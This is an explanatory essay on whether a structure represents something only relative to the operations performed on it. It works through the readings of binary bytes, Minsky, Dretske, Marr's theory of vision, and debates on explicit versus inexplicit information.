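# Does a structure represent something only relative to the operations a user can perform on it?

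## What does it mean for a structure to represent something relative to operations?

Representation is the relation between something that carries meaning, such as a map, a sentence or a pattern of nerve activity, and whatever it is about. Psychologists explain how a person reaches for a cup partly by how the brain represents the cup's position, engineers ask what a layer of an artificial neural network represents, and programmers choose a representation for dates or colours before they write much code. These fields share no definition of representation. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) review the notion across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science in *Use and usability*, and they allow that perhaps no single concept would satisfy even all the co-authors.

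A map, a string of bits or a pattern of neural activity can match many things at once. On one view, it represents one of them only because some user can perform certain operations on it. The opposing view is that it has its meaning whether or not anything ever uses it. One standard starting point for the debate is the vision scientist David Marr's description of a representation as a formal system for making certain information explicit. Teachers of computing tend to assume the first view. In the lecture *Coding Theory* (1995), the mathematician Richard Hamming told a class that the bits in a machine have no inherent meaning and that the way a symbol is processed determines what it means.

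### One byte, three numbers

A byte is a row of eight binary digits, such as 10000010. Philosophers call a thing that represents something a vehicle. Here the vehicle is the row of digits, or the eight voltages that realise it in a chip. A vehicle's content is what it represents. *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) uses "content" as shorthand for the objects, properties and conditions that a representation is about. One vehicle can have different contents in different settings. Shea's example is the string "barn", which names a farm building in English and means "child" in Swedish.

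The byte has at least three common readings. In the unsigned convention, each digit stands for a power of two and the leftmost is worth 128, so the byte reads as 128 + 2 = 130. In two's complement, the usual convention for whole numbers that may be negative, the leftmost digit is worth −128, so the byte reads as −126. In sign and magnitude, a leftmost 1 is a minus sign and the other seven digits give the size of the number, so the byte reads as −2. *Data Representation* (McQuain, 2014) lists the same three conventions for 32 digits, where the same patterns cover either the numbers from zero to about 4.29 billion or a range of about 2.15 billion on each side of zero.

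The eight digits alone don't favour one reading, but operations on them do. An operation is a procedure that reads, compares, combines or changes vehicles. For example, adding 00000001 to the byte by ordinary binary addition yields 10000011. Comparing the original byte with 00000001 is another operation, which gives a different kind of evidence.

| Reading | 10000010 | 10000011 | Has the number gone up by 1? | Is 10000010 larger than 00000001? |
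|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned | 130 | 131 | Yes | Yes |
| Two's complement | −126 | −125 | Yes | No |
| Sign and magnitude | −2 | −3 | No, it has gone down | No |

Addition rules out sign and magnitude, but not unsigned or two's complement. The University of Oxford's *Lecture 4* explains that when the leftmost digit is 1, the two's complement value equals the unsigned value minus 2ⁿ, where n is the number of digits. For a byte with an unsigned value of 130, that is 130 − 256 = −126. The two values therefore always leave the same remainder on division by 256, and an eight-digit adder keeps only that remainder, so one circuit serves both conventions. According to course notes from the University of Edinburgh, modern computers no longer use sign and magnitude for integers because it complicates addition circuits.

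Comparison distinguishes the two remaining interpretations, because an unsigned comparison puts the byte above 00000001 and a signed comparison puts it below. A processor therefore needs both. The University of Washington's *Representations* points out that the MIPS family of processors has extra "less than" instructions just for unsigned numbers. Nothing in the digits indicates which instruction is right, so the choice lies with the user, meaning whatever performs the operations, whether a person, a program, or a later stage of the same machine. A program treats the byte as 130 if it compares with the unsigned instruction and as −126 if it uses the signed one.

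Addition and comparison don't fully determine which numbers a set of bytes represents. Suppose someone reads every unsigned byte as double its usual value, so that 10000010 stands for 260 and 00000001 for 2. Addition still comes out right (260 + 2 = 262), and so does every comparison. Multiplication doesn't, because 00000001 times itself gives 00000001, which would now mean that 2 × 2 = 2. Overflow raises another problem. Adding 1 to 11111111 gives 00000000, which is correct in two's complement (−1 + 1 = 0) but wrong for unsigned numbers (255 + 1 = 0). Either the adder got an unsigned sum wrong, or the bytes never represented unsigned numbers. Anyone who thinks operations determine what a structure represents needs a way to tell these two cases apart.

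And no amount of arithmetic fixes what the number is a number *of*. It could be metres or euros.

### Minsky's three-place relation

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, gave an early and unusually exact statement of the relative view in *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965). By his definition, A* models A for an observer B to the extent that B can use A* to answer questions about A that interest B. Minsky called this relation "inherently ternary" because it holds among the model, the thing modeled and the observer.

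Minsky argued that any attempt to define a model without reference to the investigator's intentions, such as by its resemblance to its object, ends in a circular definition or in vagueness about "essential features". A desk globe, for example, shares the Earth's shape and the layout of its continents, but not its weight or molten core. Whether the globe has the essential features depends on what someone wants to know. Someone can use it to find out whether Lima lies west of New York, but it is hardly a model at all for someone who wants to know the Earth's mass, because weighing the globe won't help them.

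Suppose the byte is in a file of land elevations, in metres, and two observers use it to check whether a certain spot lies below sea level. The first compares the byte with zero using the signed instruction and gets yes, while the second uses the unsigned instruction and gets no, as it would for every byte, because no unsigned number is below zero. Minsky treated the quality of a model as a further matter, and held that A* is a good model, in B's view, to the extent that its answers agree with A's on the questions B cares about. If the spot is 126 metres below sea level, the first observer has a good model of it and the second has a bad one, although both use the same byte.

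The definition doesn't explain how B's questions come to be about A. This gap is harmless when B is a person, whose questions are already about A. The surveyor knows that the file is about elevations, and this knowledge, rather than any operation on bits, makes the number about the ground. If B is a component of a brain or a program, we still have to explain how its "questions" come to be about anything.

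Minsky also noted that using a model requires a way to encode questions and decode answers, and he did not expect an intelligent machine to have a clear boundary between that coding machinery and the knowledge itself. So the information an observer gets from a structure may come partly from the structure and partly from the operations performed on it.

### Access, form and content

People who say that representation is relative to operations may be making any of three claims, and they differ a good deal in boldness.

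The claim about access, which is hard to deny, is that how easily a user can get information from a structure depends on the operations available. A user who can inspect single digits can immediately see that the unsigned binary number 10000010 is even, because its last digit is 0. Finding out whether the number is divisible by seven takes more work, unless the user has a circuit built for that purpose.

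The claim about form is that operations settle what kind of representation a structure is, such as a list, an image or a sentence. A lift serving floors 0 to 7 might store its calls in a byte, with one digit for each floor, counting from the right, and a 1 wherever somebody has pressed the call button. The byte 10000010 then records calls from floors 1 and 7. A controller that tests the digits one at a time treats the byte as a checklist. Another controller might use the whole byte to look up an instruction for the motor in a table of 256 rows. For that controller the byte is more like an arbitrary name for a situation. In both cases the byte represents that somebody is waiting on floors 1 and 7, so representations can differ in form without differing in content.

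The bold claim is the one about content, that what a structure is about, or whether it is about anything, depends on operations. "Barn" is a familiar example. Shea describes a neural one, in which the same pattern of firing may stand for a place or for an episode in the animal's past, depending on how the brain's processing is set up.

One can consistently accept that a user's access to what a structure represents depends on the operations they can perform, but deny that the content itself does. Suppose a hospital encrypts a patient's record and then loses the key. The staff can no longer read the file, but it would be odd to say that it has stopped being about the patient. If they later found the key, they would say that they had recovered the record, not that they had made a new one. Baker and colleagues mention a way of talking that conflates access with content, on which an encrypted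 file represents its original contents only for those who hold the key and the means to use it.

The philosopher Fred Dretske worked out a notion of information that keeps them apart. For Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given the reading, there is certain to be some. The receiver's knowledge appears in the formula and the receiver's skill at reading gauges does not. Two people with the same background knowledge, one of whom cannot read the dial, stand before the same information. This gives a precise sense in which something about a structure stays fixed while access varies. It falls short of content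 in the full sense, because information as Dretske defines it can never be false, and a signal that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle.

A defender of the claim about content has a good reply to the hospital case. In a one-time pad, a cipher whose key is as long as the message, the same scrambled string can be decrypted into any message of that length, such as a patient's record or a love letter, depending on the key. The string specifies the record only because a clerk once applied a particular operation to that record's text. If this reply succeeds, content depends on an operation that someone performed in the past, so losing the key today does not change the content.

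### Which operations, and whose?

That reply relies on an ambiguity in "relative to operations", which can mean operations that a user could perform or those it actually performs. Baker and colleagues distinguish states that a system can use from states that it does use. Their example is a laboratory task in which a person watches a field of moving dots and judges which way the field as a whole is drifting. Many states of the nervous system carry information about the direction of single dots or clusters, and later stages could use all of them, but perhaps only a few contribute to the final judgement. A researcher who requires only usability will count all of these states as representations of direction, while one who requires actual use will count only those few.

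Neither standard gives a satisfactory result for the byte. If possible operations count, 130 and −126 are both candidates again, since any programmer could apply either comparison. We would also have to limit which operations count as possible. As Baker and colleagues observe, calling a format usable always assumes something about what the decoder can do, and with a powerful enough decoder even the raw output of the retina represents which object a person is looking at. If only performed operations count, a byte to which a program has done nothing but add 1, well away from the edges of the range, represents neither 130 nor −126 in particular, and a byte that a sensor writes but nothing ever reads has no content.

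The philosopher Ruth Millikan takes a middle position in her *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes* (2021). For Millikan, the relevant use is *proper* use, which is what natural selection or learning has fitted the user to do with vehicles of that family, regardless of what it does on a given occasion. On this view, the unread byte can still represent something, provided that the system has the right kind of history.

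The other ambiguity is whether the user is inside or outside the system. Dive into Systems' *Summary*, from a textbook on computer systems, leaves the meaning of bits to "programs or the people running them". The two usually agree, so nobody needs to choose between them, but they can differ. For example, a flood-control program might open a valve whenever a signed comparison puts an elevation below zero, while the technician's screen prints the same byte as an unsigned number. A byte that stands for −126 metres to the program, the user inside the system, would then open the valve, while the technician would read it as 130 metres.

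Minsky passed from one sort of user to the other within a paragraph. The definition starts with an observer who stands apart from the model. Minsky then turned to a man, M, who answers questions about the world, and credited the ability to a model W* inside M, with "ourselves" in the role of B. The model has moved indoors and the observer has stayed outside. A stricter internal view does without the onlooker. Shea explains how that could work with honeybees, which fly to a food source after following a nestmate's dance. The follower need not understand the dance. It needs only a causal disposition to fly to the corresponding place, and on theories of this type the disposition helps to make it the case that the dance means that place. (Shea's own theory of content gives such consumers no special role, though it too does without an inner interpreter.)

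### The unread map

One objection to the relative theory is that a structure can represent something even if nobody uses it. Suppose a surveyor draws an accurate street map of Chicago, locks it in a safe and dies before anyone else reads it. The lines on the map still cross where the streets cross. Philosophers call this kind of match a structural correspondence. If someone opens the safe fifty years later and uses the map to find the way to the lake, it will work because it already matched the city before they found it. On this view, the relative theory gets the explanation backwards, since people can use the map to get around Chicago because it represents Chicago.

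The philosopher Robert Cummins holds a strong version of this view. As Millikan reports it, a representation equally represents everything that shares its structure, and use determines only the target, the thing the representation is supposed to match on a given occasion. Separating target from content allows for misrepresentation, where the content is false of the target. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, someone sees a crumpled newspaper blow down the street and takes it for a cat. The newspaper is the target, and the content concerns a cat. Similarly, a tourist who uses a map of Chicago in Boston is applying it to the wrong target.

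The surveyor in the story complicates the example slightly, because drawing a map is also an operation. A patch of dried mud whose cracks happen to follow the street plan of Chicago would avoid this complication. Many people would hesitate to call the mud a map, but Cummins's version of the view implies that it represents the city.

Millikan makes a more fundamental objection. Whether two things match depends on which of their parts count as objects and which relations among those parts count, and there are endless ways to choose. With the right choice, the map matches Chicago or anything else. Likewise, the byte 10000010 corresponds to 130 under one rule and to −126 under another. Anyone who thinks an unread map still represents something has to say what, other than a reader, selects the rule.

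## What did Marr mean by a system that makes information explicit?

In *The Philosophy and the Approach* (Marr, 1982), the opening chapter of a posthumous book on vision, Marr defined a representation as "a formal system for making explicit certain entities or types of information". He also included in the representation a specification of how the system makes them explicit.

Marr came to the definition from brain science. Since the 1950s physiologists had been finding single nerve cells that respond to edges, to bug-like spots and even to hands, and Marr at first shared the excitement. By the early 1970s he had begun to doubt that this work would explain vision. Finding a cell that fires only when someone sees their grandmother, Marr argued, would show that the cell exists, but not why the brain has it or how to build one out of simpler cells. So he moved to the laboratory at MIT where Minsky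 had gathered a group to work on such problems by writing programs. A programmer has to decide what to write down at each stage of a calculation, and Marr's definition describes what that decision involves.

### The definition, clause by clause

Marr used "formal" to mean only that a system has a set of symbols with rules for putting them together. A musical score is formal in this sense, and so is an image treated as a grid with a grey level at each point.

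The word "certain" matters because a representation makes some things explicit and not others. A musical score, for example, makes the pitch and order of the notes explicit, but not where the players sit.

The specification is a rule that assigns symbols to things. For ordinary numerals, which Marr called Arabic, the rule is to break a number into multiples of powers of ten and write the multiples in a row, with the largest power on the left. Unsigned, two's complement, and sign and magnitude all use the same strings of eight digits, but they are different representations in Marr's sense because their rules differ. On his account, neither "37" nor the byte 10000010 represents a number without such a rule.

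Marr also distinguished a representation from a description, which is the result of using a representation on a particular thing. Binary notation is a representation, and 100101 is the description of thirty-seven in that notation. Most other writers call the individual string a representation, so what this reference calls a vehicle is usually a description in Marr's vocabulary. The distinction goes back to a memo by Marr and Nishihara (1977), *Representation and Recognition of the Spatial Organization of Three Dimensional Shapes*, which defines shape as the geometry of an object's surface, so two statues of a horse from the same mould have the same shape. A description of that shape may be rough or very fine.

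### Thirty-seven in three notations

Marr's main example was the number thirty-seven. He wrote out the sum only for the Arabic numeral, and the other two rows below follow the same pattern.

| Notation | Description | What the description makes explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 37 | 3 × 10 + 7 × 1 |
| Binary | 100101 | 32 + 4 + 1 |
| Roman | XXXVII | 10 + 10 + 10 + 5 + 1 + 1 |

Anyone who has one of these descriptions and knows the rules can work out the other two, so all three contain the same information about the number. They differ in what a reader can get from them quickly. An Arabic numeral is easy to recognize as a power of ten because it is a 1 followed by zeros, as in 1000. In binary the same number is 1111101000, which lacks that pattern. Powers of two are easier to recognize in binary, where 1024 is written as a 1 followed by ten zeros. Marr called this a trade-off, since any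 representation makes some information explicit at the expense of other information, which may be quite hard to recover.

The notations also differ in the arithmetic they make easy. Marr thought that adding, subtracting and multiplying are all easy in Arabic or binary numerals and hard in Roman ones, especially multiplying. He was a little unfair about addition. To add XXXVII and XXVI, we can pool the letters, which gives five Xs, two Vs and three Is, and then exchange the Xs for an L and the Vs for an X. The answer is LXIII, or 63. But multiplication bears him out. In Arabic numerals, 37 × 26 takes two lines, 37 × 6 = 222 and 37 × 20 = 740, which add up to 962. The second line is just 37 × 2 with a zero on the end, because a digit's position shows its power of ten. Roman numerals have no such shortcut. Multiplying each of the six letters of XXXVII by each of the four letters of XXVI gives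 24 small products, which we then have to collect. (Marr added that this was a key reason why Roman mathematics never developed as it had in "the earlier Arabic cultures", which gets the chronology backwards.)

What is easy in a notation also depends on the method. Pooling symbols works for adding Roman numerals but not Arabic ones, since pooling the digits of 37 and 26 gives only a 3, a 7, a 2 and a 6. Engineers face a similar choice between binary, which suits electronic circuits, and decimal, which people want to type and read. Marr reported that general-purpose computers of his day mostly converted to binary and back, while pocket calculators and business computers mostly worked in decimal throughout, which made their circuits less efficient.

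### Choosing a representation along with an algorithm

Marr held that nobody completely understands an information-processing machine without understanding it at three levels. His example was a supermarket cash register.

At the top level, which Marr called computational theory, we ask what the machine computes and why. The cash register adds because addition fits how we think prices should combine. Buying nothing should cost nothing. Neither the order of the goods nor paying for them in two separate piles should change the total. Returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. Marr claimed that these conditions define addition, which is slightly too strong. The eight-digit adder from the previous section, which keeps only the remainder on division by 256, satisfies all of them, yet it would charge 44 for goods worth 300. Even a full list of such rules can therefore fail to determine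 which operation a machine performs.

At the middle level, one chooses a representation for the input and output and an algorithm for turning the input into the output. There are usually many possible representations, and which algorithm will work depends heavily on the one chosen, although several algorithms may suit the same representation. With Arabic numerals, for example, the register can add the rightmost digits first and carry. The bottom level is the hardware. A child adding on paper and a register using transistors may follow the same algorithm.

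The hardware can also influence the choices above it. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) presents an earlier version of the scheme, with four levels, and uses the example of the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. Someone with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will use an algorithm called the fast Fourier transform, while someone with a laser and photographic plates will use an optical method. So the basic operations a machine can perform help determine the algorithm, which in turn favours some representations over others.

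On this scheme, we know what the symbols will be about before we choose them. At the top level we establish that the cash register deals in prices, and at the middle level we choose how to write them. Marr's definition is suited to a designer deciding how to write information down. Someone who finds a byte in an unfamiliar machine must instead work out what was written.

### A bucket seen from above

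Marr thought that seeing takes several representations, one after another. Elizabeth Warrington's 1973 lecture at MIT influenced him greatly. She described patients with damage to the right parietal lobe who could recognise a water pail from the side but, when they saw it from above, vehemently denied that it could be a pail. Patients with damage on the left often couldn't name an object or say what it was for, yet could convey that they grasped its shape, even from an odd angle. Marr concluded that the brain stores an object's shape separately from its use, and that vision can work out the shape without recognising the object.

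The rest of *Vision* (Marr, 1982) is largely about how it could do so. The philosopher Frances Egan describes the general pattern in an encyclopedia article (Egan, in *Vision*): at each stage the visual system constructs a representation that makes some of the information in the image explicit, in a form efficient for later use. The bucket seen from above is a good test case because the most useful fact about its shape is nearly invisible.

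The process starts with the image, which makes only the brightness of each point explicit. Brightness depends on the shape of the surface, how much light it reflects, the lighting and the viewpoint. A dark point on the bucket might be in shadow or painted black.

The next representation, the primal sketch, makes explicit where the brightness changes and how those changes are arranged in the image. Imagine a row of points across the edge of the bucket's rim, with these brightness values:

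10, 10, 10, 40, 70, 70, 70

The differences between neighbours are 0, 0, 30, 30, 0, 0, and the differences between those differences are 0, 30, 0, −30, 0. The last list passes from positive to negative at the middle of the edge. Marr called such a place a zero-crossing. For a whole image I, he and his colleague Ellen Hildreth proposed first blurring it with a bell-shaped filter G, to remove detail below a chosen size, and then applying the operator

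∇² = ∂²/∂x² + ∂²/∂y²,

which plays the part of the second differences and treats all directions alike. Since ∇²(G ∗ I) = (∇²G) ∗ I, where ∗ means applying a filter at every point of the image, a single filter can do both jobs. A wide filter finds blurry changes such as the edges of shadows, and a narrow one finds fine detail.

From the zero-crossings, the visual system builds symbols for edges, blobs, the ends of lines and groups of these. For the bucket, the main result would be two circles, one inside the other, from the rim and the base. The symbols don't yet indicate which circle is nearer, but they are already useful for stereo vision, which has to find the same spot on the bucket in both eyes' images. An edge or a blob helps with this because it corresponds fairly closely to something on the surface itself, whereas a grey level can't identify a spot on the surface independently of the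 optics.

In an early memo that MIT later put online, *On the Purpose of Low-level Vision* (Marr, 2004), Marr even proposed that later processes should have access only to this symbolic description, not the original image. His reason was economy, since early vision could then run almost on its own. But later processes would also be unable to use anything the description left out.

The 2½-D sketch makes explicit how far the visible surfaces are from the viewer, which way they face relative to the viewer, and where these quantities change abruptly. Marr drew it as a field of needles. The length of a needle shows how steeply the surface slants away from the viewer, and its direction shows which way it slants. On the base of the bucket, which faces the viewer squarely, the needles are points. On the inner wall they are long, and just outside the rim the depth jumps to that of the floor.

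Marr asked whether the brain represents both the distance and the orientation of surfaces. If it stored an accurate distance for every point, it could compute orientation "on demand" by differentiation, that is, from how distance changes between neighbouring points. He doubted this, since people can judge the orientation of a surface to within a degree or two but are poor at comparing the distances of surfaces in different parts of the visual field. Shading and surface contours also give information about orientation directly. He concluded that the brain probably represents orientation quite accurately and distance only roughly. So when Marr asked what the brain represents, he didn't count everything that one could calculate from its state. He didn't use "represent" strictly, however, and elsewhere described some information as "represented only implicitly".

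The 2½-D sketch changes whenever the viewer moves, so it is poorly suited to recognising objects. A system that relied on it would have to store a separate description for each view of a bucket. The 3-D model avoids this by describing a shape in coordinates that belong to the object. It makes explicit the object's main axes and the sizes and arrangement of its parts. A bucket's axis runs from the centre of its base to the centre of its opening. From the side, a program can find this axis from the outline. From above, the axis points almost straight at the viewer, and the program may pick a wrong one, perhaps through the two flanges that hold the handle. If the resulting description matches nothing in memory, the circles of the base and opening suggest another candidate, a line through both their centres. Depths in the 2½-D sketch would help to settle whether the circles lie far apart along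 that line. The program can then look the shape up in a catalogue of stored models, starting with the most general ones.

In the foreword to the 2010 edition of Marr's book, his former student Shimon Ullman wrote that later studies had challenged the central role this theory gives to 3-D models, and that computer vision had turned almost entirely to methods based on how objects look from different views. Ullman expected that people use both 3-D models and views. Marr's definition of a representation does not depend on which of these people use.

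### Judging a representation of shape

Marr and Nishihara proposed three criteria for judging a representation that is meant for recognising shapes.

- **Accessibility.** Can a program compute the description from an image without using too much time or memory? This is about the cost of producing a description, whereas the claim about access concerns the cost of getting information out of one.
- **Scope and uniqueness.** Which shapes can the scheme describe, and does each of them have one standard description? If a shape could have several, the system would face the extra problem of deciding whether two descriptions are of the same shape.
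- **Stability and sensitivity.** Similar shapes should have similar descriptions, but small differences should still show.

These criteria often conflict. Marr considered describing shapes as stacks of small cubes, which could describe almost anything, but shifting an object by half the width of a cube could change its description considerably. Cubes a foot wide would largely solve that problem, but a person would then be a stack of about six cubes, without arms or legs. Similarly, a stick figure that uses one long stick for a whole animal gives a very stable description, while many short sticks show the bend in a leg. Marr and Nishihara recommended grouping solid parts of various sizes into modules, with coordinates centred on the object. The 3-D model does this, so it can describe an arm as a single stick in one module and as several smaller sticks in another.

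Grouping symbols also lets a system name the groups. Marr and Nishihara valued this because other processes can then refer to a whole group efficiently.

Marr and Nishihara used the human arm to show how much the size of the symbols matters. The 2½-D sketch covers a person with small patches. The arrangement of the patches contains information about the arm, but finding the arm takes sophisticated analysis. A stick figure can represent the arm with one symbol, but if no stick is shorter than an arm or a leg, the figure leaves out the fingers. Marr and Nishihara therefore distinguished information that a representation makes explicit, information that is available but not directly obtainable, and information that the representation discards. How much work it takes to find the arm among the patches depends on the operations a system has, but no operation on the stick figure alone can recover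 the fingers.

### Where operations come in

Marr's definition of a representation doesn't mention a user. He brings in users when he gives reasons for preferring one representation to another, and those reasons are nearly always about operations.

Marr was clearly committed to the claim about access, writing that the choice of a representation has "a far-reaching effect on the ease and difficulty" of later operations. According to Marr (1977), in *Representing Visual Information*, the limitations of the processes that create and use a representation also help to determine its structure. What the system can compute from an image matters most in the early stages of vision, and what recognition needs matters most later. The housefly needs much less. Its visual system detects whether a surface is looming, whether a small patch is moving against the background, and the patch's angle and angular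 speed. That is enough for landing and for chasing other flies, and Marr thought it extremely unlikely that a fly has any explicit representation of the world around it.

Marr's position on the claim about form is less clear. For him, the kind of representation depends on its coordinate system, its basic symbols and how it organises them, while operations are reasons for choosing one kind over another. Of the two lift controllers in the previous section, one reads the byte as a checklist and the other reads it as an entry in a table, but both pair calls from floors 1 and 7 with 10000010. Whether they use the same representation depends on whether a digit-by-digit rule and a table of 256 rows count as the same specification, and Marr gave no way to decide that.

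The problem is worse for brains, where there is no written specification to consult. Marr said that the early visual representations are centred on the retina, meaning that they specify spatial relations on the viewer's retina. The brain could do that in many ways, and he warned that it doesn't require a grid of coordinates laid out across the cortex. To find out what the brain represents, he relied heavily on what people can do, such as how accurately they judge a slant. His text is compatible with taking these abilities as evidence of a form that the representation has independently of them. It is also compatible with the claim about form, on which having the form consists in supporting such judgements.

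Marr did not commit to the claim about content, and he often wrote as though it were false. He started with something in the world and asked how to describe it. He also thought it critically important that the symbols in the primal sketch correspond to real physical changes on the surface. After showing how to find zero-crossings, he remarked that "we have no right to call these edges" unless we say why. The philosophers Shagrir and Bechtel cite this remark in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* as evidence that his top level includes an account of how a computation relates to the physical world. They report that Egan, by contrast, thinks the computational theory is purely mathematical and talk of edges is a gloss on it. If Marr's right to speak of edges comes from the way surfaces produce images, it doesn't depend on what later stages do with the symbols.

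But two passages in Marr partly support the relative view. In one, a fly may chase an elephant a hundred yards away as if it were another fly a few inches away. Marr explained that the chase fails because the fly's built-in parameters are for a nearby fly, not an elephant. Either animal can produce the same signal, so he must have been relying on what the chase is for. This is close to Millikan's idea of proper use.

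The other is his account of a description as the result of *using* a representation to describe something. Taken literally, this requires a writer but not a reader. The surveyor's map of Chicago would be a description even if it stayed in the safe forever, because the surveyor applied a scheme to the city. The cracked mud would not be a description, however well it matched the streets. Content would then depend on a past operation by someone or something, as with the encrypted hospital record. Marr probably didn't intend this as a theory of content, since he was explaining his terms to people who wanted to build seeing machines.

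People agreed on the specification for numerals, but nobody wrote one for the visual cortex. By Marr's definition, a pattern of nerve activity describes an edge only within a system that has the right specification. He left open whether that specification comes from how the brain produces the pattern or from what later stages do with it.

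## When is information explicit rather than merely present?

Marr distinguished what a representation makes explicit from what a reader can only work out from it, but he gave no general test for telling them apart. For example, the byte 10000010 contains two 1s, an even number. The eight digits together determine that the number is even, but no single digit records this, and a reader who inspects one digit at a time has to check all eight. To catch errors in storage or transmission, engineers often add a ninth digit, the parity bit, which records whether the number of 1s is even (0) or odd (1), even though a reader could work this out from the other eight.

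Most people would agree that the parity bit makes explicit something that was already present, but it is less obvious why. Kirsh (1990) contrasted two explanations in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* On the structural view, information is explicit if some part of the structure records it. On the process view, it is explicit if a user can get at it quickly. The parity bit meets both conditions, so to choose between the views we need cases that meet only one.

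### Why words look explicit

The structural view is natural if one thinks of information as text. *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner 2005) attributes it to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who held that thinking is the manipulation of symbols. For Fodor, a system explicitly represents something if one of its symbols encodes it through the symbol's syntactic features, which are roughly how the symbol is built from its parts. He also held that a thought can cause behaviour because of its content only if there is such a symbol for it. He made an exception for the most basic rules, which have to be built into the machinery because a system that had to look up a rule for following each of its rules would never get started.

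Kirsh warned against taking written language as the model of explicit information. According to Steiner's summary, he found four properties that make words seem explicit. A word has a definite location, it can move to another sentence and keep its meaning, its meaning is definite, and people who know the language grasp that meaning directly, without translating. The first three look like properties of the word, but the fourth also depends on the reader, which fluent readers seldom notice. This dependence is easier to see in the grammatical English sentence "Police police police police police", which means that police who are policed by other police themselves police police. Every word is visible, but most people have to work out what the sentence means.

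Kirsh therefore replaced the four properties with conditions that mention what a user can do:

- The user can easily separate the symbols from one another.
- Identifying each symbol and its meaning is trivial.
- The user can read the symbols in constant time, and they fit within its span of attention.
- What a symbol makes explicit depends on which processes it sets off in constant time.

### What constant time requires

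Explicitness, Kirsh wrote, "really concerns how quickly information can be accessed". One test is whether the information can be accessed in constant time, meaning that the number of steps doesn't grow with the size of the structure. Checking the last digit of a binary number shows whether the number is even, which takes one step however long the number is, so that information is explicit. Checking whether the number of 1s is even takes a step for every digit, so that information is present but not explicit, unless somebody has added a parity bit.

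Kirsh also allowed for degrees of explicitness, which he proposed to measure by how much computation a particular creature must do to extract the information. The numeral "5" represents the number five more explicitly than "the fifth root of 3125", which is more explicit than "the seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125". But someone who has memorised the powers of five can answer the last one from memory, so practice can make information explicit for a reader even when the text stays the same.

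One weakness of the constant-time test is that its result depends on what counts as a step. The lift controller that looks up whole bytes in a 256-row table could find the parity of any byte in one look-up, and a similar table could answer any other question whose answer depends only on the eight digits. For structures of a fixed size, then, everything present could count as explicit. The test becomes demanding only when the structures can grow, because each extra digit doubles the number of rows. A table for 64 digits would need about 18 billion billion.

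The test's other weakness is that almost no whole sentences pass it, because a long sentence takes longer to read than a short one. Yet sentences were the clearest examples of explicit information to begin with. Kirsh's measure of degree avoids this result, but it draws no sharp line between explicit and implicit.

### Easy access without a separate symbol

Steiner thinks Kirsh still required explicit information to have a distinct physical vehicle, as well as being quick to access. The philosophers Andy Clark and Hugh Clapin dropped the vehicle requirement, mainly because of neural networks. A network that has learned to recognise cats and dogs stores that knowledge in its connection weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one unit affects another. The same weights may help it recognise both animals, and perhaps none of them records any one fact about cats. For Clark and Clapin,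 the network's knowledge can still be explicit if the network can use it easily and in various ways. Clark proposed placing information on two scales, ease of use and variety of uses.

Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie based a theory of consciousness on the idea that patterns of activity in a network, unlike patterns of weights, are explicit vehicles. Clapin (1999), in *What, exactly, is explicitness?*, replied that we can't determine which vehicles are explicit without considering the processes that use them. Schröder (1999), in *What has consciousness to do with explicit representations and stable activation vectors?*, made much the same objection. Daniel Dennett's definition of explicitness, which Steiner quotes, requires a physically structured object, such as a formula, but also a mechanism for reading it.

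Steiner rejects both views. Against Fodor, he argues that brains probably don't contain stable, movable symbols with one meaning each, and that knowledge stored in weights can influence behaviour without any symbol for it. He argues that Clark and Clapin describe the abilities of the system instead of the vehicle. Suppose an early stage of vision passes a list of edges to one later stage and to nothing else. The list is physically there and the later stage uses it, but it would fail a test that requires many uses. Steiner also wants explicitness to distinguish a phone number that someone is recalling now from one they could recall if asked, and ease of access doesn't distinguish them.

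On Steiner's own definition, a system explicitly represents something at a given time if and only if it then contains a distinct physical structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying that content. Distinct structures can overlap. If units 1, 2 and 3 fire for a cat and units 3, 4 and 5 for a dog, the patterns share unit 3 but remain distinct. If exactly the same units carried both contents at the same moment, neither would be explicit. This definition handles the phone number well. But "has the function of" makes explicitness depend on processes again, since Steiner identifies a vehicle partly by its role and connections.

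Martínez and Ezquerro (1998), in *Explicitness With Psychological Ground*, also look for a position between the two views. Their three conditions for explicit information keep a structural requirement but make explicitness a continuous dimension. They support the conditions with psychological research, including Annette Karmiloff-Smith's work on how children's knowledge develops. A graded view with a structural requirement seems more promising than either extreme. It allows for both the parity bit having its own place in the structure and some users benefiting from this more than others, with the controller that uses the 256-row table hardly benefiting at all.

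### The queen that comes out early

Information can shape what a system does even when the system has no symbol for it and can't retrieve it. Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program complain about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet the rival program contained nothing that meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

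Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asked how such information could be in a system, which he called CHESS. He first set aside a dull possibility. CHESS might have a general rule about its highest-rated piece, and use it during play to write itself the goal of deploying the queen. In that case the information would be explicit after all. Cummins then described three ways in which it could be there without CHESS ever writing it down. (He allowed "information" to be false, unlike Dretske.)

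The information might lie in the order in which the program does things. A program for finding faults in circuits might check the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. If it is now checking capacitors, the power supply has passed, although no entry in its memory records this. CHESS might similarly consider its lowest-rated pieces first and move on to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move among them. If its programmer had the middle and end of the game in mind and made it favour aggressive moves, few moves by the other pieces would score well in the opening, so CHESS would get to the queen too soon.

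Information might lie partly in the surroundings. Cummins imagined directions to his house that use only left and right turns and counts of crossings and houses. The directions lead to one particular address, but nobody can work out the address without walking the route or following it on a map. If he also gave directions of this kind to his friend Paul's house, nobody could even tell from the directions alone whether he and Paul lived in the same place. In the chess case, CHESS might play to control the centre of the board, and good opponents might regularly exploit this so that only the queen could protect its knights. CHESS would then bring its queen out early because of both its own tactics and its opponents' play.

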